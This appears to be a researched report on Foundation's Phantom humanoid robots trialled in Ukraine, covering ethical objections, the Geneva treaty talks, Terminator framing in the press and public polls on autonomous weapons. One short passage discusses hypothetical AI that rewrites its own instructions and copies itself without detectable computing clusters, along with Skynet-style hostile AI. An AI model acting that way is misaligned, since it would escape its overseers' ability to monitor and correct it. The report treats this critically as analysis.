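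Language models also sort the events and write the titles and summaries, using three news articles for each event. The OECD does not check the articles and asks people not to report the entries as its official views. The models classed all three entries as hazards, meaning that harm could plausibly follow, whereas an "incident" requires actual harm. That label is fair, but the summaries contain the same sort of exaggeration as the press. The March entry describes the robots as being tested in "combat and reconnaissance roles", and the May entry calls them autonomous. The entries are a useful record of news coverage but add no evidence about the trial.

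### The objections and Foundation's replies

#### War could become easier to start

Jennifer Kavanagh, director of military analysis at the Washington think tank Defense Priorities, told TIME, "The human cost of war sometimes keeps us out of war." Sháněl has the same worry about robot soldiers.

Campbell illustrates the danger with a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. Sending a crewed US Navy ship to break it would be a grave step, but sending an uncrewed submarine would feel much less confrontational, and so would China's decision to sink it. Even if every machine worked perfectly, each side might take a series of steps that seem low-stakes but together could bring on a war that neither would have risked with crews on board.

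Kavanagh also sees a "slippery slope" towards taking people out of the decision to fire. Neither side can see what the other has allowed its machines to do, so each may assume the worst and loosen its own rules.

LeBlanc replies that robots spare soldiers from death and trauma. He told TIME that if humanoids fight humanoids, war "becomes an economic conflict", and "that's all for the better." This is a good argument about how wars are fought, but it doesn't address Kavanagh's concern about how often they happen. It even supports her case, since a rich country can more easily start a war that costs it only money.

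Her argument also has limits. The Taiwan case is hypothetical, and Russia has kept fighting in Ukraine despite enormous losses, so casualties do not restrain every leader. Casualties probably restrain elected governments most, because voters can punish them, and those are the governments Foundation wants as customers.

#### Would robot armies deter war?

The founders' fuller answer to Kavanagh is that robots would prevent wars. LeBlanc, like Pathak, compares them to nuclear weapons, and argues that giant humanoid armies would cancel out each side's tactical advantage and so make escalation less likely. Pathak told the BBC, in an article that Hiru News reprinted in full, that a ground force of hundreds of thousands of robots could be a deterrent. He told TIME that "a cold war is genuinely a good thing" because it speeds up innovation, and that he wants China to have humanoids too.

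The comparison is weak because losing a robot army would not destroy a country. LeBlanc's own picture of war as an economic conflict weakens it further, because countries have less reason to be deterred by robot battles if they are cheaper and less bloody, as he expects.

Ukraine is a partial test of the deterrence claim. Both armies use huge numbers of drones, and the fighting continues. When each side's machines offset the other's, the result can be a stalemate as easily as peace. A defender of the claim could answer that deterrence is about preventing wars, and that Russia invaded before either side had such fleets. That's a fair reply, but it leaves the claim with no supporting example.

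Collin Otis, a co-founder of Scout AI, expects machines to fight machines until one side clearly wins. He thinks the loser will then surrender because no nation would want to expose its people to the victorious machines. As with nuclear weapons, the threat is to a population. The threat works only if the winner might really send robots against people, which is hard to reconcile with Foundation's talk of restraint and precision. A reader of The Independent (Uganda) asked in a comment whether people would still have to go in after the humanoid armies had demolished each other, since the causes of the conflict would remain.

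Deterrence also requires an enemy to know roughly what it is facing, and states can't judge the software in a robot army as easily as they can count missiles. Campbell raises the possibility that hackers could turn a fleet against its owner.

A country with many cheap robots could plausibly deter some attackers by making an invasion slow and expensive. Ordinary weapons deter in the same way, so the comparison with nuclear weapons adds nothing. Walking robots are still some way from providing even this kind of deterrence. After Ukrainian ground robots captured a Russian position, RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) warned against reading too much into the event and predicted that ground robots would mainly support infantry for the foreseeable future.

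#### Nobody may be clearly responsible for abuses

Bonnie Docherty, who lectures at Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, objects to delegating "life-and-death decisions" to machines. She told TIME that the legal, ethical and accountability concerns "outweigh any potential benefits".

If a humanoid malfunctions and kills a civilian, there may be nobody to hold criminally responsible. Criminal law usually looks for somebody who intended the harm or knowingly ignored the risk, but the programmer never chose the civilian as a target and the commander never ordered the shot. The International Committee of the Red Cross says in *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* that users of autonomous weapons probably won't know who or what the weapons will hit.

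Foundation replies that a person will approve every attack, as TIME understood Pentagon rules to require. This answers much of the objection, because an identifiable person would be responsible for each shot. A robot that records what it sees might also make a crime easier to investigate than one committed by frightened soldiers with no witnesses. The reply is weakest on the quality of the approval, because an operator with a camera picture, a suggested target and a few seconds to decide could be blamed for an error they had little chance of catching.

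The promise also depends on the rules behind it. Duncan reported in August that the Pentagon was rewriting its policy on autonomous weapons, and that President Trump had blamed his predecessors for making it too hard for troops to get AI. In November, InternetUA reported the company's condition that a person keep the final decision on force, but Pathak allows exceptions. He told the BBC that a robot might have to fire by itself to avoid a catastrophic outcome, and he saw other situations in which human approval was "less critical", in the BBC's paraphrase. Open Magazine nonetheless summarised the interview as ruling out exceptions. Docherty's objection applies in full to the exceptions Pathak described.

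#### A machine cannot grasp what killing means

Peter Asaro, a roboticist and philosopher who chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, raised an objection that better engineering would not resolve. "It's a question of human dignity," he told TIME. He said robots "are not moral or legal agents" and will never understand the ethics of what they do. On this view, a killing can wrong the victim even when the target is lawful and the aim is perfect, because nobody considered whether that person should die.

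Asaro would object even to a robot that made no mistakes. Campbell raises the separate problem of misjudgement, imagining a child running towards a soldier with open scissors, which any adult would recognise as harmless and a robot might not. Better software could fix that. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, holds a view similar to Asaro's. "Some decisions must remain forever human," he said in Geneva in August, in a speech that Duncan reported.

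LeBlanc answers that robots feel no fear or fatigue and would therefore show more restraint than soldiers. An American official argued more broadly at the UN that human judgment in war is "often flawed". Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril, sees "no moral high ground" in making a land mine rather than a more intelligent weapon.

These replies matter if the aim is to save lives, but they don't answer Asaro's point, because a machine could kill fewer civilians and still understand nothing. Someone who cares mainly about the number of deaths will side with LeBlanc if the robots really are more careful, and no field trial could show that person to be wrong about dignity. Luckey's comparison is also awkward, since most countries have banned antipersonnel mines, largely because a mine cannot tell a soldier from a child.

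Asaro's objection loses most of its force when a person chooses the target and approves the shot. A rifle doesn't understand killing either.

#### People may misread a human shape

Nicole van Rooijen directs Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of non-governmental organisations. In June she repeated to the BBC the concerns about easier wars and blurred responsibility, which she has about autonomous weapons of any shape. She found the humanoid form "extra worrying" because human-like machines may come to look familiar and trustworthy as they spread through civilian life, and people may then fail to recognise a dangerous one.

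This is a prediction, and the Phantom is an odd example. The robot is black and faceless and gave a magazine reporter a sense of dread, so hardly anyone would mistake it for a friendly household helper. The risk would grow if armies bought the same models that people meet at work, and Foundation does offer the Phantom to businesses.

Foundation argues that its robots should be human-shaped because the world is built for people. A humanoid can use existing doors, tools and guns, and LeBlanc points to all the grenade launchers and Humvees the US military already owns. That explains why a customer might want a humanoid, but it doesn't address van Rooijen's concern. Campbell's article lists as an advantage that the Phantom gives off heat much as a person does, which may confuse enemy surveillance. This makes the concern worse, because a drone operator who can't tell robots from people on a thermal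 camera could also mistake a person for a robot and fire with less hesitation. Civilians near the front would face that risk even if the robots carried only food.

### Which objections apply to the two robots in Ukraine

Most of the criticism was about robots that do not exist yet. The table shows how far each concern applies to the reported trial and to two kinds of armed robot that might follow it.

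| Concern | Two unarmed robots on trial | Armed, with a person approving each shot | Armed and firing by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| War becomes easier to start | Hardly | Yes, in large numbers | Yes, in large numbers |
| Nobody is clearly responsible | Only for accidents | In part | Yes |
| Nobody weighs the killing | No | Mostly no | Yes |
| People misread the human shape | A little | Yes | Yes |
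| Falls, capture and hacking | Yes | Yes, with a gun involved | Yes, with a gun involved |

Only the practical risks in the last row clearly applied in February. Prahlad Vadakkepat, a robotics researcher at the National University of Singapore, told TIME that a person who falls next to a baby knows how to land without hurting it, and asked whether a humanoid would. An 80 kg steel robot can injure someone even when it is unarmed. Russian forces could also learn from a captured robot, as armies already do from captured drones, which store and transmit sensitive data.

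Kavanagh's objection barely applies to two robots carrying supplies. Ukraine carried out 7,495 operations with ground robots in January 2026 alone, most of them for logistics, according to UNITED24 figures cited by Wilkins. If sparing soldiers makes governments more willing to fight, those machines matter far more than two Phantoms. Ukraine also did not choose this war, so it is a poor example of a country that might start one because it has robots.

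Critics could still object that even a supply run is an early stage of weapons development. Foundation told TIME that it wants Phantoms at the front so that it can improve them through a "feedback loop" of real use, and it wants to arm later models. This is a reasonable argument against helping Foundation, though it would apply equally to tests in a San Francisco workshop.

One report makes the distinction between the first column and the others less clear. The BBC wrote in June that the US military's pilot involved handling weapons without firing them, but that "weaponisation is part of the testing in Ukraine". This conflicts with Pathak's other accounts of the trial and of when weapon tests might begin. The MK-1 he showed the BBC had no battery. The statement about Ukraine may be a misunderstanding or may describe a plan. If it is accurate, the objections to armed robots already applied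 in Ukraine.

### The treaty talks in Geneva

Van Rooijen proposes international rules to address the arms race. Guterres and the ICRC had jointly called for a binding treaty by the end of 2026 to prohibit autonomous systems that work without "meaningful human control". Campbell described a two-part plan under discussion in Geneva. States would ban autonomous weapons that are inherently unpredictable or that target people by biometric data, such as their faces. They would limit the area and length of missions for other autonomous weapons and require that a person be able to stop the machine at any time.

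The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts particular kinds of weapons. Members decide by consensus, so a few governments can block a proposal that most others support. In September an expert group ended three years of work with a report. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) called the report "significantly watered down", though a record number of states now wanted to negotiate binding rules.

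Supporters went into the November conference with a plan. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reported that Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru had proposed fifteen days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. He also cited a 29 October UN vote, in which 163 countries backed a resolution, as a sign of broad support for controls.

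The conference ended in the early hours of 21 November with less than that. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia said existing humanitarian law already covers the technology, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The members agreed that the expert group would "elaborate" an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, but left open whether it will be binding. Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, said in AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate".

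Thöni and the Swiss foreign ministry called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules, and van Rooijen told AFP that delay "puts civilians and humanity at risk". The critics got the two-year timetable in Schialer's proposal but not its commitment to a protocol. Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one, JURIST reported, but under the consensus rule that majority was not enough.

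Rules of this kind would have little effect on the robot as Foundation usually describes it, because they would not cover an unarmed Phantom and probably would not cover an armed one whose operator chooses each target and approves each shot. They would matter in Pathak's exceptions, where the robot fires because there is no time to ask the operator. The experts have until the end of 2028 to produce a text, well after Foundation plans to start making the MK-2.

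## The "Terminator" comparison in European and Middle Eastern media, March to July 2026

In the 1984 film *The Terminator*, a military computer network called Skynet turns against humanity and builds human-shaped machines to hunt down the survivors. Journalists have long used the film as shorthand for military robots, despite officials' objections. *The Pentagon's 'Terminator Conundrum'* (Perlongo, 2016) quotes a New York Times interview in which Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, complained of "so much fear out there about killer robots and Skynet". Work thought the Pentagon's future weapons would be more like Iron Man, a superhero in a powered suit, and promised that "there will always be a man in the loop".

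In a small sample of European coverage of Foundation's trial, only three outlets referred to "The Terminator" in a headline, although the comparison is easy to make with a black humanoid whose makers want to arm it. All three did so after a mid-July interview in which Pathak himself mentioned the film, to say that his robots were different.

### From the March delivery to the June reports

The first Ukrainian headlines, including the dramatic one in UNITED24 Media, did not mention *The Terminator*. *Ukraine Received Phantom MK-1 Humanoid Combat Robots* (2026), from the Belarusian opposition site Charter 97, also leaves out the comparison, though it adds the alarming claim that the machines should eventually replace soldiers at the front.

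In the United States, Wilkins made the comparison in a March article for Futurism. LeBlanc had told TIME that he wanted a robot able to use any weapon a person can, and Wilkins likened this to the killer robots of the films. The comparison is fair within limits, because it concerns what LeBlanc wants to build rather than what he had shipped. GReverse's *Foundation's Phantom MK-1 Robots Hit Ukrainian Frontlines* (2026) makes a much looser comparison, crediting the two robots with "an arsenal that would make the Terminator look outdated". The robots reportedly travelled without weapons, and the guns that TIME saw in San Francisco resembled ones already available in 1984, when *The Terminator* was released.

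Others mentioned the film to reassure people. In the headline of its April commentary on Ukrainian ground robots, RAND advised readers not to worry about "Real-Life Terminators Just Yet". In May, The Next Web quoted Toby Walsh, chief scientist at the University of New South Wales AI Institute, who thought expecting "humanoid terminator-style robots" might be "a science fiction trope". He expected tracked, flying and underwater machines to replace soldiers first.

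The June reports were also fairly restrained. Corbyn's article for the BBC had a neutral headline, and *Robot Soldiers?*, a summary of the article in the Cypriot newspaper Politis, predicted that the robots' first military jobs would be "practical rather than cinematic". RBC-Ukraine's *Robots in real war* (2026) includes the line "Universal soldier — not a myth?", which probably refers to the 1992 action film *Universal Soldier* rather than *The Terminator*.

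### The Euronews interview and the July headlines

On 16 July the European broadcaster Euronews published Pascale Davies's interview with Pathak. The English headline included both the question of when humanoid robots would go to war and his answer, "as early as 2027". The French, Spanish and Hungarian versions, Euronews' *Des robots humanoïdes au front dès 2027, selon leur PDG* (2026), *Robots humanoides en guerra, el CEO prevé que sea en 2027* (2026) and *Humanoid robotok háborúban* (2026), give the same date and leave out the Terminator. So does the Russian version, which has a headline about the robots' approaching "combat debut". In the Russian summary Foundation "warns" that humanoids may become weapons by 2027, although the company plans to arm them itself; the English summary uses "says".

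Newspapers elsewhere picked up the interview within days. Stenlund (2026), in *Humanoida krigsrobotar testas i Ukraina*, summarised it the same day for the Swedish business site Realtid, and Politis did so in English. The Polish daily Rzeczpospolita published *„Ukraiński Terminator”. Pierwsze roboty humanoidalne przechodzą testy* (2026) two days later, and the Hungarian daily Népszava published *Terminátor helyett Phantom* (2026) on 21 July. The Swedish, Polish and Hungarian outlets each named the film in a title, while Politis mentioned only "killer-robot films".

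On 25 July, the German news channel ntv published *Eric Trumps humanoide Kampfroboter kommen näher* (2026), or "Eric Trump's humanoid combat robots are getting closer", which leads with a different subject, the US president's son, an investor in Foundation. The title makes him sound like the owner, which is unfair to the founders. Still, it directs attention to people with money and influence, who are easy to forget when the story is about a killer machine.

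The comparison continued after the summer. On 23 November, after Foundation had presented the MK-2, the Russian security news site SecurityLab published *Терминаторы выходят из фантастики* (2026), or "Terminators step out of science fiction". The headline also included a reference to preparations for mass production in the United States, although Foundation had promised only early production in 2027.

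### Little coverage in the Middle East

Middle Eastern media seem to have taken much less interest in the Phantom. Searches in Arabic, Hebrew and Turkish found one article about it, Madan's *Phantom MK1*, from an Israeli site, and nothing from the big Arabic news channels. *Phantom MK1* says the trial opened a "more ambitious and unsettling phase" of the war, but its title uses the phrase "bipedal soldier". The searches did not cover Persian-language media and could easily have missed television and social media, so there may well be more coverage. Euronews also offered its July interview in Arabic, Persian and Turkish, so readers in the region could follow the story through a European broadcaster.

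Israeli outlets used this kind of language about other machines in the same war, but only after July. In August, Walla's *שליחות AI קטלנית* (2026) inserted "AI" into the Hebrew title of *The Terminator*, which means roughly "deadly mission". The article was about a Russian drone that had killed a 19-year-old student and two other people in Zaporizhzhia. According to experts and Ukrainian officials, the drone chose its target without an operator. In September, The Jerusalem Post's *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'* was about Ukraine's own robots. The quotation beneath that headline describes such a robot much less dramatically, as "a hunk of iron sent to do the job".

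The table compares eight articles about Foundation's robots. They show how some outlets covered the robots, but they are not a random sample, so they cannot show how common the "Terminator" comparison was. None are from French, Italian or Romanian newspapers. An article marked "Not in headline" may still make the comparison in its text.

| Outlet | Country | Date (2026) | Headline in English | "Terminator" | Claim that the trial was a first |
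|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNITED24 Media | Ukraine | March | "Humanoid Robot Soldiers Have Arrived in Ukraine…" | Not in headline | "One of the first", not attributed |
| Madan | Israel | March | "Phantom MK1: The Bipedal Soldier and the Future of War in Ukraine" | Not in headline | Not in headline |
| Euronews | Several European countries | 16 July | "When will humanoid robots go to war? As early as 2027, CEO says" | Not in headline | Not in headline |
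| Realtid (Stenlund) | Sweden | 16 July | "Humanoid war robots tested in Ukraine: 'Think it's like in Terminator'" | In headline | None |
| Politis | Cyprus | 16 July | "Humanoid Combat Robots Could Deploy as Soon as 2027" | Not at all | None |
| Rzeczpospolita | Poland | 18 July | "Robots go to the front. Ukraine tests American humanoids" | In the text and in a second title for sharing | Yes, not attributed to Foundation |
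| Népszava | Hungary | 21 July | "Phantom instead of Terminator: humanoid battlefield robots already in testing" | In headline | None |
| ntv | Germany | 25 July | "Eric Trump's humanoid combat robots are getting closer" | Not in headline | Not in headline |

Some reports outside the table did credit the claim to the company, as Vasylchuk did in June.

### Three ways of using the film

#### Realtid: half a quotation

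Realtid's headline quotes Pathak's comparison of Foundation's robots to the Terminator but omits that he was denying it. In Stenlund's Swedish version, he said, "I think we get this psychological reaction, that it's like in Terminator," and went on to say that in practice it isn't really so. The headline works as a hook, but it is unfair to Pathak because it makes him seem to say nearly the opposite of what he meant.

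The opening line also exaggerates by suggesting that humanoids could be on the battlefield "on a larger scale" the following year, when Foundation planned only to begin trials with weapons. The rest of the article is sober and includes a passage on the laws of war and the talks at the United Nations.

#### Rzeczpospolita: a warning

Rzeczpospolita gave its article a plain title on the page and a second one for social networks that may appear when someone shares the link. The second title begins with "Ukrainian Terminator", in quotation marks, though the robot is American.

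Michał Duszczyk wrote that the humanoids had not so far behaved like the film's Terminator, but that this would change because Foundation planned to arm them. Like RAND's "just yet", this implies that the robots are not Terminators now but that the Terminator is the next stage of development. But a gun alone would not make the Phantom behave like the film's machine, which hunts without anyone's approval, because an operator could still decide on every shot.

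Several details make the robot sound more formidable than the evidence supports. The standfirst puts the humanoids at the Ukrainian front, but the text gives their destination only as an undisclosed location in Ukraine. Duszczyk also reported that people were already calling the trial the first such deployment in history. He did not mention that Foundation made this claim, and he left out the company's qualifier, "known".

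Rzeczpospolita reported that the newest Phantom tolerates shocks of nearly 100 G, or almost 100 times the acceleration of gravity, and can therefore survive nearby artillery blasts. Politis, summarising the Euronews interview, gave the same figure as the robot's tolerance for falls, up from 12–15 G in the first model. Foundation may have said something about explosions elsewhere, but a tolerance for falls doesn't show whether the robot can withstand the metal fragments that cause much of a shell's damage. Rzeczpospolita's claim about artillery makes the robot sound much more like the Terminator than Politis's account does.

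Later in the article, Duszczyk made better use of the film by drawing attention to a larger change, the use of ordinary ground robots. He wrote that there is no need to wait for a "Ukrainian Terminator" because these robots had already completed more than 66,000 missions in the first half of 2026.

#### Népszava: a denial with a catch

"Phantom instead of Terminator" can mean that the real robot is tamer than the one in the film, or that it has come to do the Terminator's job. Népszava's article supports the first reading. It credits Euronews, gives Pathak's denial in full and attributes his claims to him. The second reading remains possible because, according to the caption, the robot mainly carries things "for now" but may soon have weapons.

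Although this article handles the film carefully, it repeats a doubtful claim from the company about the trial. It lists "clearing buildings" among the tasks that Foundation tested in Ukraine. In military usage, that means searching a building and removing any enemies inside, which an unarmed robot could hardly do alone. Politis, drawing on the same interview, listed only supply transport and reconnaissance, including mapping interiors. Even that shorter list goes beyond the supply pickups that Pathak had described to Business Insider.

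#### Jokes

Two English-language articles in July used the comparison humorously. Kotzer (2026), in *Eric Trump Is Building An Army Of Humanoid Robot Soldiers*, for the games site Kotaku, used a picture from a Terminator video game. According to the standfirst, Kotzer would be terrified "if I believed the presidential scion could actually pull this off". Amir (2026), in *Ukraine wants combat humanoid robots*, told readers of the technology site TechRadar to expect "Wall-E over Terminator", meaning robots more like the small rubbish collector in the Pixar film. Amir was writing about Ukraine's own plans for humanoids, and expected simpler wheeled machines to prevail.

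Both jokes depend on the robots not being ready. They work as criticism of a company that promises a lot, but not as an answer to what should happen if the engineers succeed.

### Foundation's own pictures

Pathak described the Terminator reaction as a matter of psychology. Foundation's design and publicity have encouraged that reaction. The robot is black and faceless, and prm.ua, RBC-Ukraine and Rzeczpospolita illustrated their reports with photographs credited to Foundation.

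The picture in Militarnyi, also from Foundation, shows the robot and LeBlanc during a weapon test. It accompanies a report that two robots had reached Ukraine for evaluation, so a reader could easily assume that those two were armed as well. Captions can correct that impression, but people remember the picture of the armed robot. ntv showed an MK-1 loading a mortar, as in the video Foundation released in May.

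By July the Phantom had come to represent combat humanoids in general. Regionews.UA's *У Силах оборони воюватимуть роботи* (2026), a report on Ukraine's plans to develop its own humanoids, used a picture of the MK-1. Ukraine's promoters of military robots also used Hollywood imagery, so the comparison did not come only from journalists. Noone (2026), in *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine’s front line*, notes that the press release for a Ukrainian competition for new robot designs included an AI-generated image of *Terminator*-like robots shooting at human-shaped targets.

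The Phantom's menacing look is partly defensible. Military equipment is often dark for good reasons, and a friendly face would raise the worry van Rooijen described to the BBC, that people may trust human-like machines too easily. A white Phantom with a smile might be more misleading. The photographs with weapons are harder to excuse, because Foundation could have shown the robot carrying supplies, as it says the robots did in Ukraine. Corbyn's photograph for the BBC, which shows Pathak in a blue T-shirt beside the robot, is much less threatening. Surveys and experiments would be needed to measure how far such pictures change people's opinions.

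### What the comparison gets right and wrong

The "Terminator" comparison is fair if it means only a humanoid with a gun, since Foundation's robot is humanoid and the company wants to arm it. In November, InternetUA reported that the developers had not ruled out armed versions if the US military asked for them.

The "Terminator" comparison is wrong about the two robots in Ukraine, which were reportedly unarmed. It is also wrong about autonomy, at least for now, though Pathak wants exceptions to human approval that could make it more accurate over time. The MK-1 also had trouble with rain and with staying upright, whereas the film's machine keeps going through gunfire and explosions.

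The film misleads most by suggesting hostile intent. Skynet wants people dead. Nothing suggests that the Phantom's software has any such aim, and none of the critics who spoke to TIME based their objections on one. They worried about what people would do with such robots. Blame is simple in the film because the machines are the villains. If an armed Phantom killed a civilian, the questions would be about the company that built it, the army that bought it and the officer who sent it in, and a story about an evil robot distracts from those questions.

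The robot in the film also combines a human shape with the ability to choose its own targets, two features that have so far appeared separately in the war in Ukraine. The Phantom has a human shape, but Foundation says it does not choose whom to attack. The Russian drone in Walla's report apparently chose its own target but did not look human. Its wreckage contained a tiny Nvidia computer, trained to recognise gas tanks and to navigate by images of the terrain. Noone describes an attack north of Dobropillya in which Ukrainian operators used three aerial drones and two ground robots with machine guns to kill five Russian soldiers. People steered those machines throughout. Someone who judged all these machines by the film would fear the Phantom most, although it is the only one not known to have killed anybody.

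### Pathak's reply

Pathak acknowledged in the Euronews interview that people think of the film, but he thought they were mistaken. He argued that nobody who simply wanted destruction would send a group of humanoids, because a bomb would be far cheaper. In his view, humanoids make sense only for missions that need precision, where an army wants to limit harm to civilians and buildings. Politis reported that he called this the next phase of precision warfare.

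Pathak is right that an army that wanted to flatten a city would not use $100,000 robots, but precision does little to distinguish the Phantom from the Terminator. In the first film, the machine searches ordinary streets and buildings for one particular woman to kill, which is close to the job Pathak has in mind for humanoids. The difference is who chooses the target and why, which his argument about cost doesn't address.

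The reply also appears to contradict Foundation's other statements. According to Stenlund, the company says it does not aim to create robot armies, but its leaders Pathak and LeBlanc had both promoted huge humanoid armies as a deterrent. Stenlund was paraphrasing, however, and the company may have meant only that it would not use humanoids for mass destruction.

Pathak also addressed the fear of a real Skynet, telling Euronews that an AI that wanted to destroy humanity would be far more likely to use drones or nuclear weapons than humanoids. This is plausible and fits the films, in which Skynet starts with a nuclear war. He thought that AI systems able to rewrite their own instructions, improve themselves and copy themselves without large, detectable computing clusters were "probably like three, four, maybe five hops away". He did not say how long a hop was, so the estimate cannot be checked.

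He was more worried about what he called "AI terrorism", in which people misuse widely available models for cyberattacks, disinformation or arming consumer drones. Népszava reported that he blamed open-source models for this. He may be right, but that danger is irrelevant to whether his own robots would be safe with weapons.

In 2016, Work answered the same comparison by promising that a person would always stay in the loop. Politis, Népszava and Realtid report no such promise in their accounts of Pathak's reply. Promising that a person would approve every shot would have been the obvious way to distinguish the Phantom from the Terminator, but Pathak could not easily have done so, given the exceptions he wants.

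## What surveys show about public opinion of armed robots

Web searches found no poll about Foundation's robots or humanoid soldiers of any kind, but they did not cover polling in Ukraine, Germany or the Middle East. The closest poll from 2026 is a July survey about robots in everyday life by YouGov and the advisory firm Breakwater Strategy. *Americans worry robots will take jobs, but not theirs* (Capelouto, 2026) reported that most Americans would accept robots in a grocery stock room, but only 39% were comfortable with them at a self-checkout. The article mentions no question about war.

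Press coverage is a poor measure of public opinion because editors choose headlines that attract readers, and reporters tend to interview people who already hold strong views. Researchers have studied attitudes to autonomous weapons for a decade, but their findings may not fully apply to the Phantom, because Foundation says that a person decides when it fires.

### Polls from 2025 and 2026

In Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026), 79% of US adults thought a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force, and Democrats and Republicans were equally likely to agree. The company surveyed 1,976 adults online for a technology policy think tank on 25 February 2026, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. When asked about AI-controlled weapons, 21% wanted the United States to develop and deploy them, 49% wanted research without deployment, and 13% opposed even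 research.

Less than two weeks later, Morning Consult put similar questions to 2,200 adults for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group. In ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), 73% supported requiring a human operator to approve lethal force before an AI-powered system could take a life, and 12% opposed it. Yet 29% agreed that AI weapons should "ever be allowed to decide on their own" to kill in war. So some people seem to want human approval as a rule but accept exceptions, which is roughly Pathak's position. Others may have agreed with whatever they read. The question about weapons deciding on their own was also odd because it called for a yes or no but offered answers from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree".

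In the Future of Life Institute's February statement, Tegmark called limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance "overwhelmingly popular", without citing a poll. That is a fair description of the support for human approval, but a bit strong for a complete ban on machines deciding to kill, since 57% of respondents in the ARI poll rejected the idea of machines ever doing so.

Polls also show some support for companies that refuse military work. Morning Consult found that 53% would let AI companies restrict how their technology is used, while 29% would make them give the military full access. YouGov (2026) found a 44% to 25% split on a similar question in March. Republican support for the companies was 43% in the first poll and 24% in the second, perhaps because the first question mentioned domestic surveillance. Neither poll was about robot makers.

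The argument that rivals will build such weapons anyway changes people's answers. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports that Gallup polled 3,128 Americans in April and May 2025 for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank. At first, 48% opposed American development of AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 39% supported it. Vigers and Lall's *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* reports that support rose to 53% when Gallup asked people to imagine that other nations had developed them first. Vigers and Lall mention only "other nations", although the Axios headline names China. The result helps LeBlanc's case, but the question asked people to assume that other nations had developed the weapons first, which he would have to prove.

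*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports the broadest recent survey. In January 2026, Ipsos asked 1,000 people in each of nine countries (China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the UK and the US) how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, on a scale from 1 to 7. Three uses were non-lethal, such as recommending safe evacuation routes. The other three involved killing, including a "defense system" that finds and destroys enemy units "without human intervention".

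People in every country rated that system lowest, but its average fell below the midpoint of the 1-to-7 scale only in the UK, at 3.89. (The midpoint is 4, though the paper gives it as 3.5.) An average doesn't show how many people approve, and the word "defense" probably raised the ratings. Still, the ratings are far from showing general horror at military AI.

Jungherr and colleagues also found that the best predictor of support by far was a belief that AI benefits society, followed by hawkish views on military force. People who objected on principle to machines making life-and-death decisions were less likely to accept the fully autonomous system, but they were no more hostile to military AI overall. Oddly, people who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive. They may think their own army can't do without such a dangerous technology, though the survey cannot confirm this.

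### The Ipsos surveys of 2017 to 2020

The older and better-known figures also come from Ipsos. In 2017 it surveyed 11,500 adults in about two dozen countries, and Ipsos' *Three in Ten Americans Support Using Autonomous Weapons* reported the American result. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots then commissioned two more surveys. Human Rights Watch (2019) reported that in December 2018, 61% of respondents in 26 countries opposed using lethal autonomous weapons in war and 22% supported it. Two years later Ipsos surveyed nearly 19,000 people in 28 countries and found 62% opposed and 21% in favour.

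The sponsor wanted a ban, but the question's wording was reasonably fair. According to Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of…*, respondents were told that such weapons would select and attack targets by themselves, unlike current drones. Human Rights Watch (2021) noted that the samples in ten of the 28 countries represented a richer and better-connected group than the whole population.

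Opinion varied widely between countries. In 2018, half of Indian respondents supported the weapons, while Israelis split 41% to 41%. In 2020, opposition was strongest in Sweden (76%), Turkey (73%) and Hungary (70%). Two of the three outlets that named the Terminator in their headlines are based in Sweden and Hungary, but those headlines appeared more than five years after the 2020 survey, so they cannot have caused the opposition it found.

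American answers vary so much with the wording that it is hard to see any trend in them:

| Date | Source | What people in the US were asked about | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2018 | Ipsos | Using lethal autonomous weapons in war | 24% | 52% |
| April–May 2025 | Vigers and Lall | The US developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons | 39% | 48% |
| April–May 2025 | Vigers and Lall | The same, if other nations do so first | 53% | 32% |
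| February 2026 | Morning Consult | Developing and deploying AI-controlled weapons | 21% | 62%, mostly for research only |
| March 2026 | ARI | AI weapons ever deciding alone to take a life | 29% | 57% |

### What changes people's minds

Survey experiments are better suited to explaining these swings. Researchers give randomly chosen groups different versions of a question, so a clear difference in the answers must come from the wording.

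*Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016) is an early study of public opinion on autonomous weapons by Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who later became a defence official under Biden. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of attitude research, gives the results of a 2015 American experiment that is apparently his. Support was 61% when the weapons were described as protecting US soldiers and more effective than the alternatives, and 41% when they were described as offensive and no more effective. Because the descriptions differed in both purpose and effectiveness, these two figures don't show how much each contributed to the gap. In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016), Horowitz concluded that "context matters" and wanted more research before anyone made firm claims about public opinion.

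Soldiers may be harder to persuade. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, wrote on the site Good Authority about an earlier American survey in which members of the military and veterans opposed autonomous weapons even more than civilians did. Families of active-duty service members were more supportive than the service members were. This complicates Foundation's main argument that robots would spare soldiers, although a soldier who distrusts autonomous weapons might welcome a robot with an operator. In a 2015 poll cited in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, 71% preferred their country to use remotely operated weapons rather than autonomous ones.

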